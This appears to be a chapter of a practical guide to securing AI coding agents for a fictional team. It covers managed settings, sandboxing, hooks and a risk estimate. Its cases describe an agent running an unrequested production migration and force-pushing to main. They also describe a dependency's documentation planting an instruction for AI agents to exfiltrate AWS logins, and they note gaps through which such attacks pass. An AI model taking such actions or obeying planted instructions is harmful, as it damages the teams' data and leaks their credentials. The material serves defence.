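
Anthropic's *Example settings files* includes a managed settings file for an organisation, but cautions that it isn't a recommended policy. This version is adapted to the invented team:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "defaultMode": "auto",
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable",
    "ask": ["Bash(terraform apply *)"],
    "deny": [
      "Bash(terraform destroy *)",
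      "Bash(git push *--force*)",
      "Read(~/.aws/**)"
    ]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "autoAllowBashIfSandboxed": false,
    "excludedCommands": ["docker compose *", "terraform *"],
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/.aws"],
      "allowManagedReadPathsOnly": true
    },
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org", "github.com"],
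      "allowManagedDomainsOnly": true,
      "allowLocalBinding": true
    }
  },
  "requiredMinimumVersion": "2.1.302"
}
```

The least obvious line is `autoAllowBashIfSandboxed`. By default, Claude Code approves most sandboxed commands automatically, and in some sessions they skip the reviewer. A team that turned on the sandbox could therefore lose some of the reviewer's checks without noticing. Setting the value to `false` sends those commands through the usual permission checks.

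The file blocks `~/.aws`, where engineers' AWS logins are stored, in two places. The `denyRead` entry covers shell commands, and the `Read` rule covers Claude Code's own file tools, which run outside the sandbox. Anthropic's example also denies access to `.env`. This team leaves that rule out because it would apply to sandboxed commands too, and the tests load their settings from `.env`. Instead, the team keeps only development passwords in that file. Sandboxed commands can also read environment variables unless a setting removes them, so production keys shouldn't be in those either.

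Docker doesn't work in the sandbox, and Anthropic says Terraform may fail to verify secure connections there on a Mac, so the team uses `excludedCommands` to run both outside it. Both then have the engineer's full access, which is another reason to fix the AWS logins first. Git over SSH also fails in the sandbox on a Mac, so the team switches its repositories to HTTPS. The team sets `allowLocalBinding` so that the tests can connect to their database, which runs in a container on the same laptop.

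A repository's settings can't loosen this sandbox, but an engineer can still exclude more commands from it in their personal settings, and Anthropic provides no setting to block that.

The team uses the hook shown earlier, which blocks migrations on the production host. The hook is stored in the repository, and a named engineer must approve any changes to it.

#### Getting the file to everyone

The team enters the settings in Anthropic's admin console, which also covers cloud sessions. Sessions that connect through another provider, such as Amazon Bedrock, don't fetch settings from the console, so the team installs a file with the same settings on every Mac as a fallback.

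According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, when a computer receives both the console and file versions, Claude Code by default takes nearly all its settings from the console and ignores the file without a warning. If someone later makes the easy mistake of adding a deny rule only to the file, most engineers won't get it. The `/status` command shows which source is in use.

#### The Codex version

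A similar policy in Codex could start with this permission profile:

```toml
default_permissions = "service"

[permissions.service]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.service.filesystem]
"~/.aws" = "deny"

[permissions.service.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.service.network.domains]
"registry.npmjs.org" = "allow"
"github.com" = "allow"
```

OpenAI says permission profiles don't combine with the older sandbox settings. If any loaded configuration file contains `sandbox_mode`, Codex normally uses the older settings and ignores the profile. A team that copies OpenAI's May configuration and then adds a profile should check which one applies and test that Codex refuses an address that isn't on the list.

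### Three cases

#### An unrequested migration

An engineer asks the agent to fix a failing test. The test fails because a database column is missing, so the agent tries to run the pending migrations. The `DATABASE_URL` variable happens to point to production.

The hook finds the production host's name in the variable and blocks the command. If the address is in a settings file, the hook misses it and the command goes to the reviewer, which blocks production migrations by default. If the reviewer mistakenly allows the migration, the sandbox will probably still stop it, because most database programs can't connect to a remote server from inside the sandbox.

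Engineers sometimes open a tunnel that makes a remote database appear at an address on their own laptop, which could defeat all three controls. The hook then finds only `localhost`, the reviewer may take the database for a test copy, and the sandbox permits the connection because the tests need local databases. The migration still fails, because only the pipeline has the production database password. If someone has left a copy of the password on the laptop, the migration goes ahead and the team has to restore a backup.

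#### A planted instruction in a dependency

The agent reads the documentation of a newly installed package, which includes an instruction for AI agents to upload the developer's AWS login to an outside address "for diagnostics".

Anthropic's probe may detect the instruction and add a warning before the agent reads the text, or the model may ignore the instruction without a warning. If the agent tries to follow it, neither its file tools nor its sandboxed commands can access the login. The reviewer should also reject the upload, since Anthropic says it is designed never to approve sending secrets outside. Finally, the sandbox blocks the connection because the address isn't on the list.

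The network limit wouldn't help if the instruction named a GitHub account, because the team has to allow GitHub. It also doesn't cover Claude Code's web-fetching tool. In either case, if the reviewer also failed, the agent could leak anything it could read, which for this team means source code and development passwords, but not customer records or a login that can change production. The team would then have to check the logs to find out what had leaked, and replace the passwords.

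#### A mistaken force push

An engineer asks the agent to tidy up the commits on a feature branch. The agent does so, but then mistakenly tries to force-push to main, which would erase a colleague's work.

The deny rule blocks a force push if the command is written in a form the rule matches. The reviewer also blocks force pushes by default. If both fail, GitHub rejects the push because main is protected. In a cloud session, Anthropic's GitHub proxy would also stop it.

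If the engineer's token has administrator rights and GitHub accepts the push, the pipeline may release an old version of the service. The team can probably restore the lost commits from a colleague's laptop, but customers could have problems with the service for about an hour in the meantime. The drawback of the deny rule is that engineers have to type the command themselves when they want to rewrite the history of their own branches, which is common and usually harmless.

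### How much risk remains?

This calculation uses invented inputs, except for the reviewer's miss rate, which comes from Anthropic's March test on real overeager actions.

- The team's agents take 600,000 actions a month, or 1,000 per engineer on each of 20 working days.
- One action in 10,000 is dangerous, which makes 60 a month.
- The reviewer misses 17% of them, leaving about ten.
- Credentials block nine in ten of those, leaving about one.

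The team starts with only the reviewer, so by this estimate better credentials reduce harmful actions from about ten a month to one. Each row in the table changes one assumption and holds the rest constant.

| Change | Harmful actions a month |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| 300,000 actions | 0.5 |
| One action in 100,000 is dangerous | 0.1 |
| Seven actions in 10,000 are dangerous | 7.1 |
| The reviewer misses 9% | 0.5 |
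| The reviewer misses 30% | 1.8 |
| The reviewer misses 54%, as with ambiguous requests | 3.2 |
| People approve every action and miss 86%, as in the tester study | 5.2 |
| A quarter of actions run in bypass mode | 2.3 |
| Credentials block half | 5.1 |

The share of actions that are dangerous matters a great deal, and nobody knows it well. OpenAI's reviewer denied seven in 10,000 actions in an internal snapshot. Some of those denials were probably unnecessary, but one in 10,000 could still be too low an estimate of the dangerous share.

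The bypass row is a good argument for the managed permission mode. In June, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. If a quarter of this team's actions ran in bypass mode, the number of harmful actions would more than double.

The calculation leaves out the sandbox, the hook and the branch protection, which should all reduce the total. But it assumes that every dangerous action reaches the reviewer, although most edits to project files don't. It also assumes that credentials work equally well on the actions the reviewer misses.

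Most of these harmful actions would be fairly minor, such as deleting a colleague's test data. If one in 50 damaged the production database, that would happen about once every four years. The team might lose an afternoon and some recent records if it had a tested backup, but without one the damage could put the company out of business.

### Keeping the stack working

To check that each control still works, the team keeps a list of commands that should fail but would do no real harm if they succeeded. An engineer asks the agent to run them, because commands typed at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox.

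| Command | Control that should block it |
|---|---|
| `touch ~/sandbox-probe` | Sandbox limits on writing |
| `ls ~/.aws` | Limits on reading AWS logins |
| `curl https://example.com` | Network list |
| `terraform destroy -help` | Deny rule |
| `git push --force --dry-run origin main` | Deny rule |
| `echo "migrate db.prod.example.com"` | Hook |

The engineer should read each error message, since a command can fail for the wrong reason. For instance, if the reviewer blocks the `curl` command, the test hasn't reached the network list. The last row works because the hook blocks any command containing the word "migrate" and the production host's name, even one that only prints them.

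The other layers need their own tests. An engineer can try to push an empty commit straight to main and try to delete an empty test storage folder with an everyday AWS login. Every three months, someone restores a backup to a separate environment.

One person reruns the command list after each Claude Code update, because updates can change what a setting does. Before version 2.1.285, for example, a repository's settings could turn unsandboxed retries back on even if a developer had turned them off in their personal settings. The rest of the team can stay on the slower "stable" update channel while that person tries the newest version. The minimum version in the managed file stops outdated copies from starting, but it doesn't end sessions that are already open, which engineers should restart.

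Some of the upkeep will be unblocking legitimate work. Engineers can't approve new domains themselves, so each new domain needs a change to the managed settings. If those changes take a week, engineers will start running commands outside Claude Code. The team should aim to answer these requests the same day.

If the stack works as estimated, about one month in three will still pass without a harmful action, so one such month is only weak evidence that the true rate is lower than the estimate.

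### A version for three people

A team of three can skip the managed settings, the central logs and the hook. It should still restrict its everyday AWS logins, turn on deletion protection, keep backups in a second account and protect the main branch. Each person should also give the agent a GitHub token without administrator rights.

A settings file committed to the repository can turn on the sandbox for all three and include the deny rule for `terraform destroy`. Auto mode is already the default. The whole setup might take two days, mostly spent on credentials and backups.

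With a tenth as many actions and the same assumptions, this team would have about one harmful action every ten months. If it kept its original AWS logins, it would have about one a month, as many as the team of 30 has with its full stack.
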